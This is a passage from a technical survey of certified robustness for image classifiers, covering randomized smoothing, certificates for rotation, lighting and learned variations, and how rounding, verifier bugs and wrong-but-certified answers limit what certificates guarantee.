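| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

For networks trained only with noise, the average certified radius on the weather, brightness and contrast group fell by 35% for CIFAR-10 and 74% for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues concluded that such networks were not ready for deployment. They argued that the pictures were not simply too hard, because other networks, without certificates, stayed accurate on them. In their explanation, Gaussian noise is equally strong in coarse and fine patterns, while photographs have very little strength in the fine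 ones, so noise training mainly teaches a network to cope with changes in fine detail. Fog and contrast changes, however, alter the coarse patterns.

Geometry probably explains some of the fall too. Two pictures with different labels cannot have overlapping certified balls, so their certified radii add up to at most the distance between them. Suppose a picture of a cat and one of a truck are 10 apart in L2 distance. If we reduce the contrast of both to a tenth, they are 1 apart, and their radii can add up to at most 1. Uniform fog also brings pictures closer together, so even a perfect classifier would lose some certified radius in fog, though it would still label the pictures correctly.

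The team's remedy, FourierMix, trains classifiers on images altered with both coarse and fine patterns and penalizes inconsistent answers. It improved every average in the table, but the radii for the weather group remained much smaller than those for unaltered images. Adding a consistency penalty to ordinary noise training, without the new alterations, produced more than half of the improvement on that group.

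The most recent direct test of certified training on corruptions appears to be *CTBENCH*, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025, first released in 2024). It covers networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, mostly with interval bounds. On MNIST-C, certified training improved on ordinary training for every corruption except brightness, where both certified and adversarial training failed. Certified networks did especially well on images reduced to the digits' outlines, while adversarially trained networks did better on images with an added stripe.

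The failure on brightness may be due to the black background of MNIST digits. A network can resist changes of up to 0.3 by treating every value below some threshold as black. If brightening lifts the whole background above that threshold, the network receives an input unlike any in its training data.

Classifiers with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images, and the radius used in training made little difference, with a few exceptions. If the gains came directly from larger certified balls, both should have mattered more. The gains seem more likely to be a side effect of how certified training changes the network.

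Mao and colleagues report consistent results for CIFAR-10-C, but they divide a network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on unaltered ones, which favours networks whose original accuracy is low. Their best certified network at 8/255 labels 54.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 91.27% for ordinary training. Even if corruption did not reduce the certified network's accuracy, an ordinary network would match it on corrupted pictures by keeping about 60% of its original accuracy. On MNIST, the two kinds of network are within about a percentage point of each other on unaltered pictures, so the gains there are more convincing.

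Training directly on natural variation seems to work better when that variation is the main concern. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a learned model of weather to generate realistic snow and rain in training images of traffic signs. Classifiers trained on these images consistently did better in snow and rain than ordinary or adversarially trained ones. Searching for the most damaging generated weather gave the best results, but random samples did about as well and took less computation. The study compared this approach with adversarial training, not certified training, so it is only indirect evidence about certified networks.

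### Norm balls as a model of an attacker

Norm balls describe changes in weather poorly, but they were originally meant to describe a deliberate attacker. Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend them on these grounds in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Several of these researchers also develop Lipschitz certificates, so they have a stake in the answer, but their main argument is a theorem that readers can check.

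Let D be the distribution of unaltered pictures, and let D′ be the distribution after an attacker has moved each picture by up to ε. If the true label never changes within that distance, then

accuracy on D′ ≥ certified accuracy on D.

If a picture is correctly classified and certified, the classifier gives it the same label wherever the attacker can move it, so the answer stays correct as long as the true label also stays the same. For example, the LipNeXt network with 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 keeps at least that accuracy on the test set against any attacker limited to that radius, provided the true labels don't change.

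As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate covers a harmful change whether or not anyone meant to cause it. But small harmful changes rarely occur by chance, so a certificate is most useful against someone who is looking for them.

Robustness within a norm ball is also a minimum standard. If faint noise can change a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", the network is relying on something other than the visible animal, and coping well with rain would be a poor reason to trust it in a security system. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". This seems right where attackers can make such changes. For a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, which nobody is trying to fool, accuracy in poor light may matter more.

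Another argument for norm balls is that they define precisely which pictures count as similar, which a proof requires. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define visual similarity in general. A second neural network could measure it, but an attacker might then fool both networks. The experiments in *E-LPIPS* support this concern. LPIPS, a learned measure of similarity, matches human judgement much better than pixel distances do, but the researchers easily made pairs of pictures that it rated as close although people saw them as completely different. They also made pairs that it rated as far apart although people could hardly see a difference. Certificates for a single specified change, such as rotation, avoid this problem because they don't need a general measure of similarity.

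Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that norm-ball robustness improves robustness to other changes. The gains on noise, blur and most MNIST-C corruptions support this claim, but the results on fog, contrast and rotation show that it doesn't hold in general.

Critics have called the attacker model too weak because real attackers don't have to stay inside a ball. Researchers have fooled face recognition with patterned glasses and used stickers to make classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10-sized picture and changes the values under it by 0.5 moves the picture an L2 distance of 6.2, far outside any ball in common use. Critics have also called the model too strong because it lets the attacker set every value separately, which someone holding a sticker in front of a camera cannot do.

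Norm balls fit best when the attacker can edit the image file itself. Mangal and colleagues mention web content that makes an ad-blocker treat an advertisement as harmless. The advertiser controls every pixel and wants the advertisement to look the same to readers, so adding faint noise is an obvious method. But the advertiser could also move the advertisement sideways by one pixel. Readers would be just as unlikely to notice this change, and a certificate for the original image would probably not cover it.

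## Certificates for rotation, lighting and learned variations

Rotating a photograph can change nearly all of its pixel values, but a single number, the angle, determines every change. To obtain a semantic certificate, researchers describe a change by a few settings, such as an angle or a brightness level, and prove that the label stays the same over a whole range of them. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, write φ(x, α) for the picture x after a change with setting α. The property to prove is

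for all α in S: f(φ(x, α)) = f(x),

where S is the chosen range of settings.

When there are only a few settings, a proof can cover all of S. For example, 600 intervals of a tenth of a degree cover every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. The rotated copies form a curve inside the input cube, so the certificate covers zero volume, even though every picture on the curve is a recognisable version of the original.

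### Adding noise to the settings

Randomized smoothing needs little alteration for some of these changes. For brightness, for example, the system brightens or darkens the image by many random amounts, classifies each version and takes a vote. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) proved that if applying a change with setting α and then β has the same effect as applying it once with α + β, the usual formula, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), gives a certified radius in units of that setting, such as the amount of brightening.

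Suppose a brightness change adds the same number to every pixel value, and the noise is applied to that number. If σ = 0.3 and the winning label gets at least 95% of the vote, the radius is 0.3 × 1.645, or 0.49, so the label is constant for any even brightening or darkening of up to 126 levels. Noise applied to the pixels instead, with the same σ and vote share, would give an L2 radius of 0.49, which on a CIFAR-10 picture allows an even brightening of only 2.3 levels.

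Applying two Gaussian blurs in a row also equals applying a single blur, whose squared radius is the sum of the two squared radii. A system can try every whole-pixel shift, since there are only 1,257 ways to move a picture by at most 20 pixels.

Li and colleagues certified that predictions for 87.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 70.0% of ImageNet pictures stay correct under brightness changes of up to 0.4. Attacks within the same range cut the accuracy of ordinary networks to 42.6% on CIFAR-10 and 18.4% on ImageNet.

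These proofs apply to the formula, which differs from what a camera does. Adding 0.4 to a pixel value of 0.8 gives 1.2, which an ordinary image file can't store. If the camera clips it to 1, subtracting 0.4 gives 0.6, not 0.8. Clipped changes therefore don't combine by addition, and the simple theorem doesn't cover them. The formula also brightens every pixel equally, whereas a cloud or a lamp changes the light more in some parts of a scene than in others.

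### Rotation

A norm ball large enough to contain a picture's rotated copies would be useless for certification. Sharif and colleagues measured L2 distances of at least 15.8 between two small photographs and their slightly rotated and shifted copies. A typical CIFAR-10 picture is about 13.9 from a uniformly grey one. Balls of radius 15.8 around a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a horse would therefore usually both contain the grey picture, and a classifier could then satisfy both certificates only by giving the dog and the horse the same label.

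Smoothing over angles avoids this problem but creates another. After a rotation, most of the new pixel positions fall between old ones, so software fills in each value by averaging the nearest old pixels. This interpolation blurs the picture slightly each time. For example, moving a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by half a pixel averages each pair of neighbours and gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Moving it by another half pixel gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single move of one whole pixel would have kept the bright spot intact, as 0, 1, 0. Similarly, rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees, so the smoothing theorem no longer applies.

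Fischer and colleagues solved this in 2020 with two layers of smoothing. The inner layer adds pixel noise, which makes the label constant within a small L2 distance E. If E is larger than the interpolation error, a picture gets the same label whether it is rotated twice by 15 degrees or once by 30 degrees. The outer layer can then vote over random angles as if rotations added up exactly. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, an early result on large photographs. They estimated E by sampling, which adds another small chance of error.

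Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), covers the curve of rotated copies with a chain of ordinary L2 balls. It rotates the picture to a series of sampled angles α₁, α₂ and so on, and uses pixel noise to find a certified radius around each copy. It then bounds the largest gap in the chain:

M = max over α in S of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖.

M is the greatest distance from any rotated copy to the nearest sampled one. If all the sampled copies get the original picture's label and M is smaller than their smallest certified radius, every rotated copy lies within a certified ball and gets that label too.

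Computing M exactly would mean checking infinitely many angles. TSS instead measures the distances at finely spaced angles between each neighbouring pair of samples, then limits the distances in between with a Lipschitz bound on how fast the squared distance can change. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 sampled angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, and the calculation took under two seconds per picture. The calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so they can reuse the result for any network.

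The balls can be small because the sampled angles are close together. If 556 angles cover a range of 60 degrees, no angle is more than 0.054 degrees from a sampled one. A rotation that small moves the earlier two-tone picture an L2 distance of about 0.04, less than a third of the usual radius of 36/255. The voting takes much longer. With up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, one picture could need 5.6 million runs of the network. TSS usually needs far fewer because it stops sampling at an angle once the radius is clearly large enough.

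| Change | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | ImageNet, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness ±0.4 and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±0.2 | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2 and any L2 change up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Scaling ±30% and brightness ±0.3 | 54.2% | 23.4% |

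Li and colleagues calculated each percentage from 500 test images, so the margins of error are up to 4.4 percentage points. DeepG, an earlier verifier, had certified only 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

A classifier with certificates doesn't always withstand attacks better than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, attacks that searched for the worst rotation within 30 degrees cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 21.4%, while the TSS classifier kept 69.4%. On ImageNet the two were about equal, at 37.0% and 37.8%. When the attacks changed the image's size by up to 30%, the ordinary ImageNet network kept 49.8% and the TSS classifier only 36.4%. The attacks may have missed some of the ordinary network's failures, but on this evidence the ImageNet certificates for scaling came with a considerable loss of accuracy.

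The rotation is also somewhat artificial. TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which removes about a fifth of a square image. This stops the corners from changing abruptly as the picture turns, but a tilted camera would bring new scenery into them.

### Combining changes

Adding brightness changes to rotation lowers certified accuracy by only two to four points in the table. Combining more transformations lowers it further. Li and colleagues certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures for shifts alone of up to 20 pixels, but only 58.2% for blur, shift, contrast and brightness together, even with shifts limited to 5 pixels and contrast and brightness changes to 10%.

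Computation is a harder limit for changes that involve interpolation, because TSS has to sample their settings. If rotation needed 556 angles and scaling needed 556 sizes, the two together would need about 309,000 combinations. Six such settings would need about 3 × 10¹⁶. The same exponential growth rules out covering the input cube, which has far more dimensions. Li and colleagues combined rotation with brightness and scaling with brightness, but did not report a result for rotation with scaling.

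### The original picture and the one received

Fischer and colleagues point out that if x′ is a rotated copy of a picture x, a certificate for all rotations of x′ may not cover x, because turning x′ back by the right angle gives a slightly blurred version of x. By contrast, a large enough certified ball around an altered picture does contain the original.

Most rotation certificates therefore start from the unrotated picture. Researchers can compute them on a test set to estimate how often a classifier withstands rotation, but a deployed system receives only x′, which may already be rotated. Fischer and colleagues' strongest method works at run time. It calculates bounds on every original picture that could have produced x′, then allows for the interpolation error of all of them. This takes longer and gives looser certificates.

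Like a norm-ball certificate, a rotation certificate covers only versions of one picture. Even a certificate for every rotation angle of a cat photograph doesn't cover a photograph of the same cat from another side, because rotating a flat picture can't reveal parts of the cat that the original didn't capture.

### Learning the variation from examples

Moving a lamp changes highlights and shadows in ways that depend on the shape of every object in the scene, so a simple formula can't describe the change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn it from pairs of pictures in which one is a changed version of the other, such as the same room under different lighting.

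They train a generator g that takes the original picture x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed picture. During training, a second network works out a code for each pair, and the generator tries to rebuild the changed picture from it. The learned perturbation set is then everything the generator can produce from codes of limited length:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

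Joining the generator to the classifier gives a single function of z, and an ordinary norm-ball certificate for that function covers the whole learned set. The ball now limits the latent code, so a small change in z can change thousands of pixels together. Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing this way to image corruptions and to lighting changes in a collection of real scenes photographed under many lights.

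Such a certificate depends on how well the generator imitates real changes. Wong and Kolter measure this by searching the learned set for the closest match to a real changed picture. Their average error was 0.005 for CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If the CIFAR-10 figure is a mean squared error on values between 0 and 1, the closest generated picture typically differs from the real one by about 0.07 per value, or 18 brightness levels. That is an L2 distance of 3.9, nearly 28 times the usual certified radius. The real picture would then lie well outside the set that the proof covers, even if it looks like the generated one.

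They also proved that training the generator well enough makes this error small, but note that such generators may not reach the theoretical limit in practice. A low average error on held-out pairs is still useful evidence, although it can't guarantee that the generator covers a new change in lighting.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of this kind, called "real-world distribution shifts", which joins a generator to a classifier for MNIST digits. The generator shears (slants) the digit, and the verifier must prove that the classifier is right for every latent code in a ball. The benchmark's input dimension is 792, which would match the 784 values of an MNIST picture plus eight latent numbers. The picture stays fixed, so apparently only the eight latent numbers vary.

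The benchmark has remained in use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the problems that the verifier CORA attempted. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it for another verifier, ACT, under the name "dist_shift_2023". The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether verifiers can handle a generator and a classifier together. But slanted digits are very different from changing weather, and shear is simple enough to describe with a formula.

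### Changes described in words

A vision-language model, such as CLIP, converts pictures and sentences into vectors called embeddings, which it scales to length 1. Training places a picture's embedding close to those of sentences that describe it. To classify a photograph of food, the model compares the photograph's embedding with those of "a photo of a gyoza", "a photo of a samosa" and so on, and picks the closest.

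In June 2026, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, used this to certify changes that a user describes in words. The user supplies two sentences, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", whose embeddings define a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part inside this plane and a part at right angles to it, then turns the first part towards "triangular" by an angle φ while leaving the second alone. Along this path, the lead of one class over another has the form

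lead = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are known numbers. If they are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.01, the lead reaches zero at 48 degrees and the label changes there. Solving this equation for every pair of classes gives an exact list of the intervals on which the label is constant. In one example the label was "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and "samosa" after that.

The calculation needs no sampling and no new training data, but the proof applies to a path through embeddings, and the embedding of a real photograph of a more triangular gyoza may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues can therefore extend the certificate to every embedding within a distance δ of the path. They tried a range of values for δ but did not measure how far the embeddings of real photographs are from the path.

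The main experiments compare the path with sequences of pictures. For three datasets of pets, flowers and food, AI models generated pictures that changed gradually. For eight datasets, real photographs were arranged in order. The experiments fit a reference path to each sequence and compare the share of each path on which the label stays the same. The comparison method, ExactLine, follows a straight line between two pictures.

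For changes in car colour, the average difference from the reference was 32.8 percentage points for ExactLine, 11.3 for the path defined by words alone, and 6.2 when a reference picture set how far the path went. The improvement over ExactLine was small for aircraft viewpoint (31.9, 26.8 and 27.4 points, in the same order). For aircraft backgrounds, the path defined by words alone did worse than ExactLine, at 14.9 points against 13.0.

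These percentages measure agreement between two paths, not certified accuracy. For the real photographs, the vision-language model ordered the pictures by their similarity to the sentence, so the reference isn't independent of the embeddings being tested. Some of the 0.0% differences are also less impressive than they look, since two paths can agree simply because the label never changes on either. The method seems useful for finding which described changes might alter a model's answer, but it provides weak evidence about what happens when the object in front of the camera changes.

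### Noise shaped by similar pictures

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that needs neither a formula nor a generator. For each picture, the method finds the 500 nearest neighbours in the data and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which those neighbours vary. It then adds random noise along these directions only, with more noise where the neighbours vary more. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j and r is the certified radius from the usual smoothing formula, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ in that direction and has no extent in the directions the method leaves out.

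The team tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, with a network that detects smiles. The main results use 100 test pictures.

| Noise setting σ | Ordinary smoothing, certified accuracy | Manifold smoothing, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

At the two highest settings, ordinary smoothing predicted only "no smile". When the task was to label each pixel of a face as hair, skin and so on, manifold smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the correct label for 84.3% of pixels, compared with 26.9% for ordinary smoothing.

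σ means different things in the two columns. In ordinary smoothing it is the size of the noise in each pixel value, while in manifold smoothing it multiplies the variation among neighbours. If similar faces typically differ from their average by 0.2 in each value, then σ = 0.5 gives noise of 0.5 per value in ordinary smoothing and 0.1 in manifold smoothing. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this difference but report that tests with matched noise sizes still suggest a benefit from keeping the noise to the neighbours' directions. They also did not train the networks on noisy pictures, which probably hurts ordinary smoothing more.

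The team used 100 noisy copies for each certificate, which limits r to 1.5σ even if every copy gets the same label. At σ = 1, the certified ellipsoid therefore extends at most 1.5 standard deviations along any one direction, which could be a substantial change in lighting or expression. But real faces differ in many directions at once. Over all 500 directions, a typical neighbour is about 22 standard deviations from the centre of its neighbourhood, and the noisy copies at σ = 1 are about as far from the original picture. Niazi and colleagues show that these copies have altered smiles, eyes and hair, but the copies lie far outside the certified ellipsoid.

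Like ANCER, the method reshapes the noise for each new input, so Súkeník and colleagues' objection to tuning the noise this way also applies. Niazi and colleagues recognise that finding neighbours by pixel distance is easier for CelebA's faces, which are all centred and upright, than for photographs in which objects can appear anywhere.

### Average accuracy when the pictures shift

Each certificate above covers one picture. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees a classifier's average accuracy when the distribution of pictures changes. It measures that change by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average change to the pictures that turns the old distribution into the new one.

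Their system alters each incoming picture once at random, for example by changing its colour balance, and classifies the result. If the random settings have Gaussian noise of size σ and the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The proof depends on overlap. If the shift in colour is small compared with the random changes, the classifier receives much the same mixture of pictures before and after. With σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the loss is at most 10 percentage points, so a system with 85% accuracy would keep at least 75%.

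An average shift of ε = 0.2 could mean that every picture shifts by 0.2, or that one in ten shifts by 2 and the rest stay the same. In Kumar and colleagues' colour scale, a shift of 2 in the red channel quadruples its strength before the picture is rescaled. The guarantee is the same in both cases and doesn't identify which pictures the classifier will get wrong. It can still be more useful than individual certificates to someone who wants to know how many errors to expect. It also takes little computation, since 100,000 samples for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds.

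One version, which picks one colour channel at random and discards the other two, kept a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. Kumar and colleagues' formula rescales each picture so that its brightest value is 1, which cancels any change in the strength of a single channel. The guarantee holds because these steps remove the information that the shift would have altered.

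Using any of these bounds after deployment requires knowing how far the pictures have shifted and that they have shifted only in the way the bound covers. The colour version gives no guarantee for fog, because no change in colour balance turns a clear photograph into a foggy one, which makes the distance between them infinite.

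## Why a constant answer is not a correct answer

A certificate for a photograph of a cat doesn't by itself show that a working system will correctly answer "cat" throughout the certified ball. That conclusion needs three more premises. Let x be the photograph, x′ any picture in the ball and t(x) the true label of x. Let f be the mathematical function covered by the certificate, and r the program that actually runs. The argument that r is right at x′ is a chain of equalities:

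r(x′) = f(x′) = f(x) = t(x) = t(x′).

The certificate proves only that f(x′) = f(x), meaning that the classifier gives a picture x′ inside the certified ball the same label as the original photograph x. The system can still be wrong about x′ if the running program disagrees with the function (r(x′) ≠ f(x′)), the classifier is wrong about the original photograph (f(x) ≠ t(x)), or the true label changes within the ball (t(x′) ≠ t(x)).

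### The program that runs

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, so it stores 16,777,217 as 16,777,216. Evaluated from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. A 64-bit format gives 1 both times. A network adds up thousands of products for every picture, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software library and how many pictures the system processes together.

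Rounding can destroy properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating-point errors can invalidate certificates. They searched for images almost exactly ε from a point where the label changes, and found some that a complete verifier wrongly certified as robust.

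A network's maker can also plant much larger discrepancies. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) added units to an MNIST network that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic and, when triggered, make the network's answers wrong. One version labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics card with a common software library, scored 98.11% when it received ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it received them singly. All eight verifiers in the study failed to detect the version triggered by precision and the hardest of three versions triggered by the order of addition, although none of the computing set-ups tested triggered the latter.

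Networks that nobody has tampered with are much less worrying. Tobler's team, which found the coding error in a well-known Lipschitz method, presented a certifier with a machine-checked proof of its code in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). The proof rules out rounding errors in the certifier's calculation, but not in the network's. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for certificates from this tool that fail when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, and found them only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the stored pictures around each certified test picture found no failures.

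Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify the rounding. The MNIST network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were now false. On CIFAR-10, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The search could have missed other false certificates.

The remedy is to leave room for rounding in the certificate. A Lipschitz method normally requires the top class's lead to exceed L · ε, where L limits how fast the lead can change. Murray requires

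lead > L · ε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can distort the lead at the centre and anywhere else in the ball. A larger L would not do the same job, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two pictures are.

For 32-bit programs, this stricter test reduced the share of MNIST pictures certified from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the share from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised it to 32.95%. In 64-bit arithmetic the test removed no certificates. It could not certify any pictures in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a limitation because, as Manino and colleagues point out, specialised chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

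Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand and ran five leading verifiers on them. Several verifiers wrongly reported that these networks were not robust, often because of numerical tolerances. The team also tested networks they knew were not robust and found a bug that made one popular verifier wrongly report robustness. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

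False "robust" verdicts are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the 2025 verification competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. But when tools disagreed, a "robust" verdict counted as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, meaning a picture in the ball that the network labels differently. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides a stricter test. Its 26 networks contain 206 planted counterexamples and were trained so that standard attacks don't find them. Ladner and colleagues list a version of it among the 2026 competition's benchmarks.

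Verifying the code itself would be the most direct solution, but current tools are far from able to do so. Manino's team tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

A randomized smoothing certificate doesn't cover a system's answers if the system saves time by skipping the vote and running the underlying network once on each picture.

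Rounding seems a minor concern at the usual radii when the network comes from a trusted source, and 64-bit arithmetic with an allowance for rounding removes most of that concern. But a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is weak evidence about how a network from an untrusted source behaves when it runs with rounding.

### The answer at the centre

Suppose a program answers "cat" for every picture. Its answer never changes, so it has a valid certificate for every picture at every radius. A single certified ball can contain the whole input cube, whereas an ordinary certificate covered a fraction of 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ by the same measure. Yet the program is wrong on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of pictures in ten classes.

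Cullen and colleagues use a random version of this example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75, whatever the picture. With σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula would give every picture a certified radius of 0.17, which is larger than the usual 36/255.

Real networks also have certificates for wrong answers. Murray reports the share of test pictures that are certified and the share that are both certified and correct, so we can calculate how often the certified answers were wrong. The table uses Murray's figures for exact arithmetic. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

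| Pictures | L2 radius | Wrong answers among all test pictures | Wrong answers among certified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 16.4% | 8.4% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 22.1% |

Certified answers were more reliable than the rest in every case, but by very different amounts. Murray also tested a set of particle-physics measurements, where the error rate fell only from 28.1% to 24.4%.

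The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often correct answers get certificates than wrong ones do. If a is the classifier's accuracy, p the share of its correct answers that get certificates and q the share of its wrong answers that do, then the odds that a certified answer is correct are

a/(1 − a) × p/q.

A program that always answers "cat" gets a certificate for every image, whether the answer is right or wrong, so a certificate doesn't change the odds that its answer is correct. Murray's CIFAR-10 network gets certificates for 62% of the images it classifies correctly and 24% of those it misclassifies, so a certificate multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by 2.6.

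### Certificates for traffic signs

*Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a certificate can help a deployed system distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers trained four small networks on ten classes from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. They then used a verifier to try to certify whatever label each network gave each test picture, at many radii. They used the true labels only afterwards, to count how many certified answers were correct.

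The best ordinary network labelled 92.7% of 4,800 test pictures correctly. At an L-infinity radius of about 0.003, less than one brightness level, roughly 75% of the pictures were certified and correct, and about 1% were certified and wrong. About one certified answer in 76 was wrong, compared with one in 14 of all the network's answers. For two simpler networks, which lacked the convolutional layers usual for pictures, about 50% of the pictures were certified and correct when 2% were certified and wrong, so about one certified answer in 26 was wrong.

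Franco and colleagues say that requiring a modest certified radius removes about 75% of the wrong answers but only about 11% of the correct ones. In their example, the share of pictures with correct answers falls from 90% to 80%, and the share with wrong answers from 8% to 2%. The odds that an answer is correct rise from about 11:1 to 40:1. A likely reason is that when a classifier is wrong about a familiar kind of picture, its top class tends to have only a small lead.

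The benefit shrinks when the images are altered. For each of several types of alteration, the team measured how well the certified radius separates correct answers from wrong ones. Their score is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, ordinary training | Separation, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Separation, adversarial training |
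|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The networks misclassified most of the rescaled signs, and the certified radius was almost useless for identifying these errors. A system that relied on certificates to catch errors would lose most of that protection when it was making the most errors.

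### Certificates far from the training data

Franco and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network's certificates get larger for inputs far enough from its training data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. If we multiply all of an image's values by an ever-larger factor, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. From then on, the top class's lead grows steadily, and the certified radius can grow with it.

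Suppose a network has one input x and, from x = 2 upwards, gives class A the score 2x + 1 and class B the score x + 3. A leads by x − 2, so the certified radius is 8 at x = 10 and 998 at x = 1,000, even if all the training examples were below 1. The theorem covers almost every starting image, as long as no two classes' scores rise at the same rate in the outer region and the ball fits inside that region.

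The theorem is less alarming for images than it sounds, because pixel values can't exceed 1 and multiplying them by a large factor gives a point outside the input cube. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof doesn't establish that random static or an unrelated photograph will get a certificate.

The team trained networks on all 43 GTSRB traffic-sign classes and tested them on unrelated pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on house numbers from SVHN. None of the 43 labels is right for a photograph of a frog, so any certificate for it guarantees a constant wrong answer. With networks trained on attacks or noise, a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than an unrelated picture in about 55% to 72% of comparisons. The radius was therefore somewhat useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but usually less so than the best of four standard detection methods.

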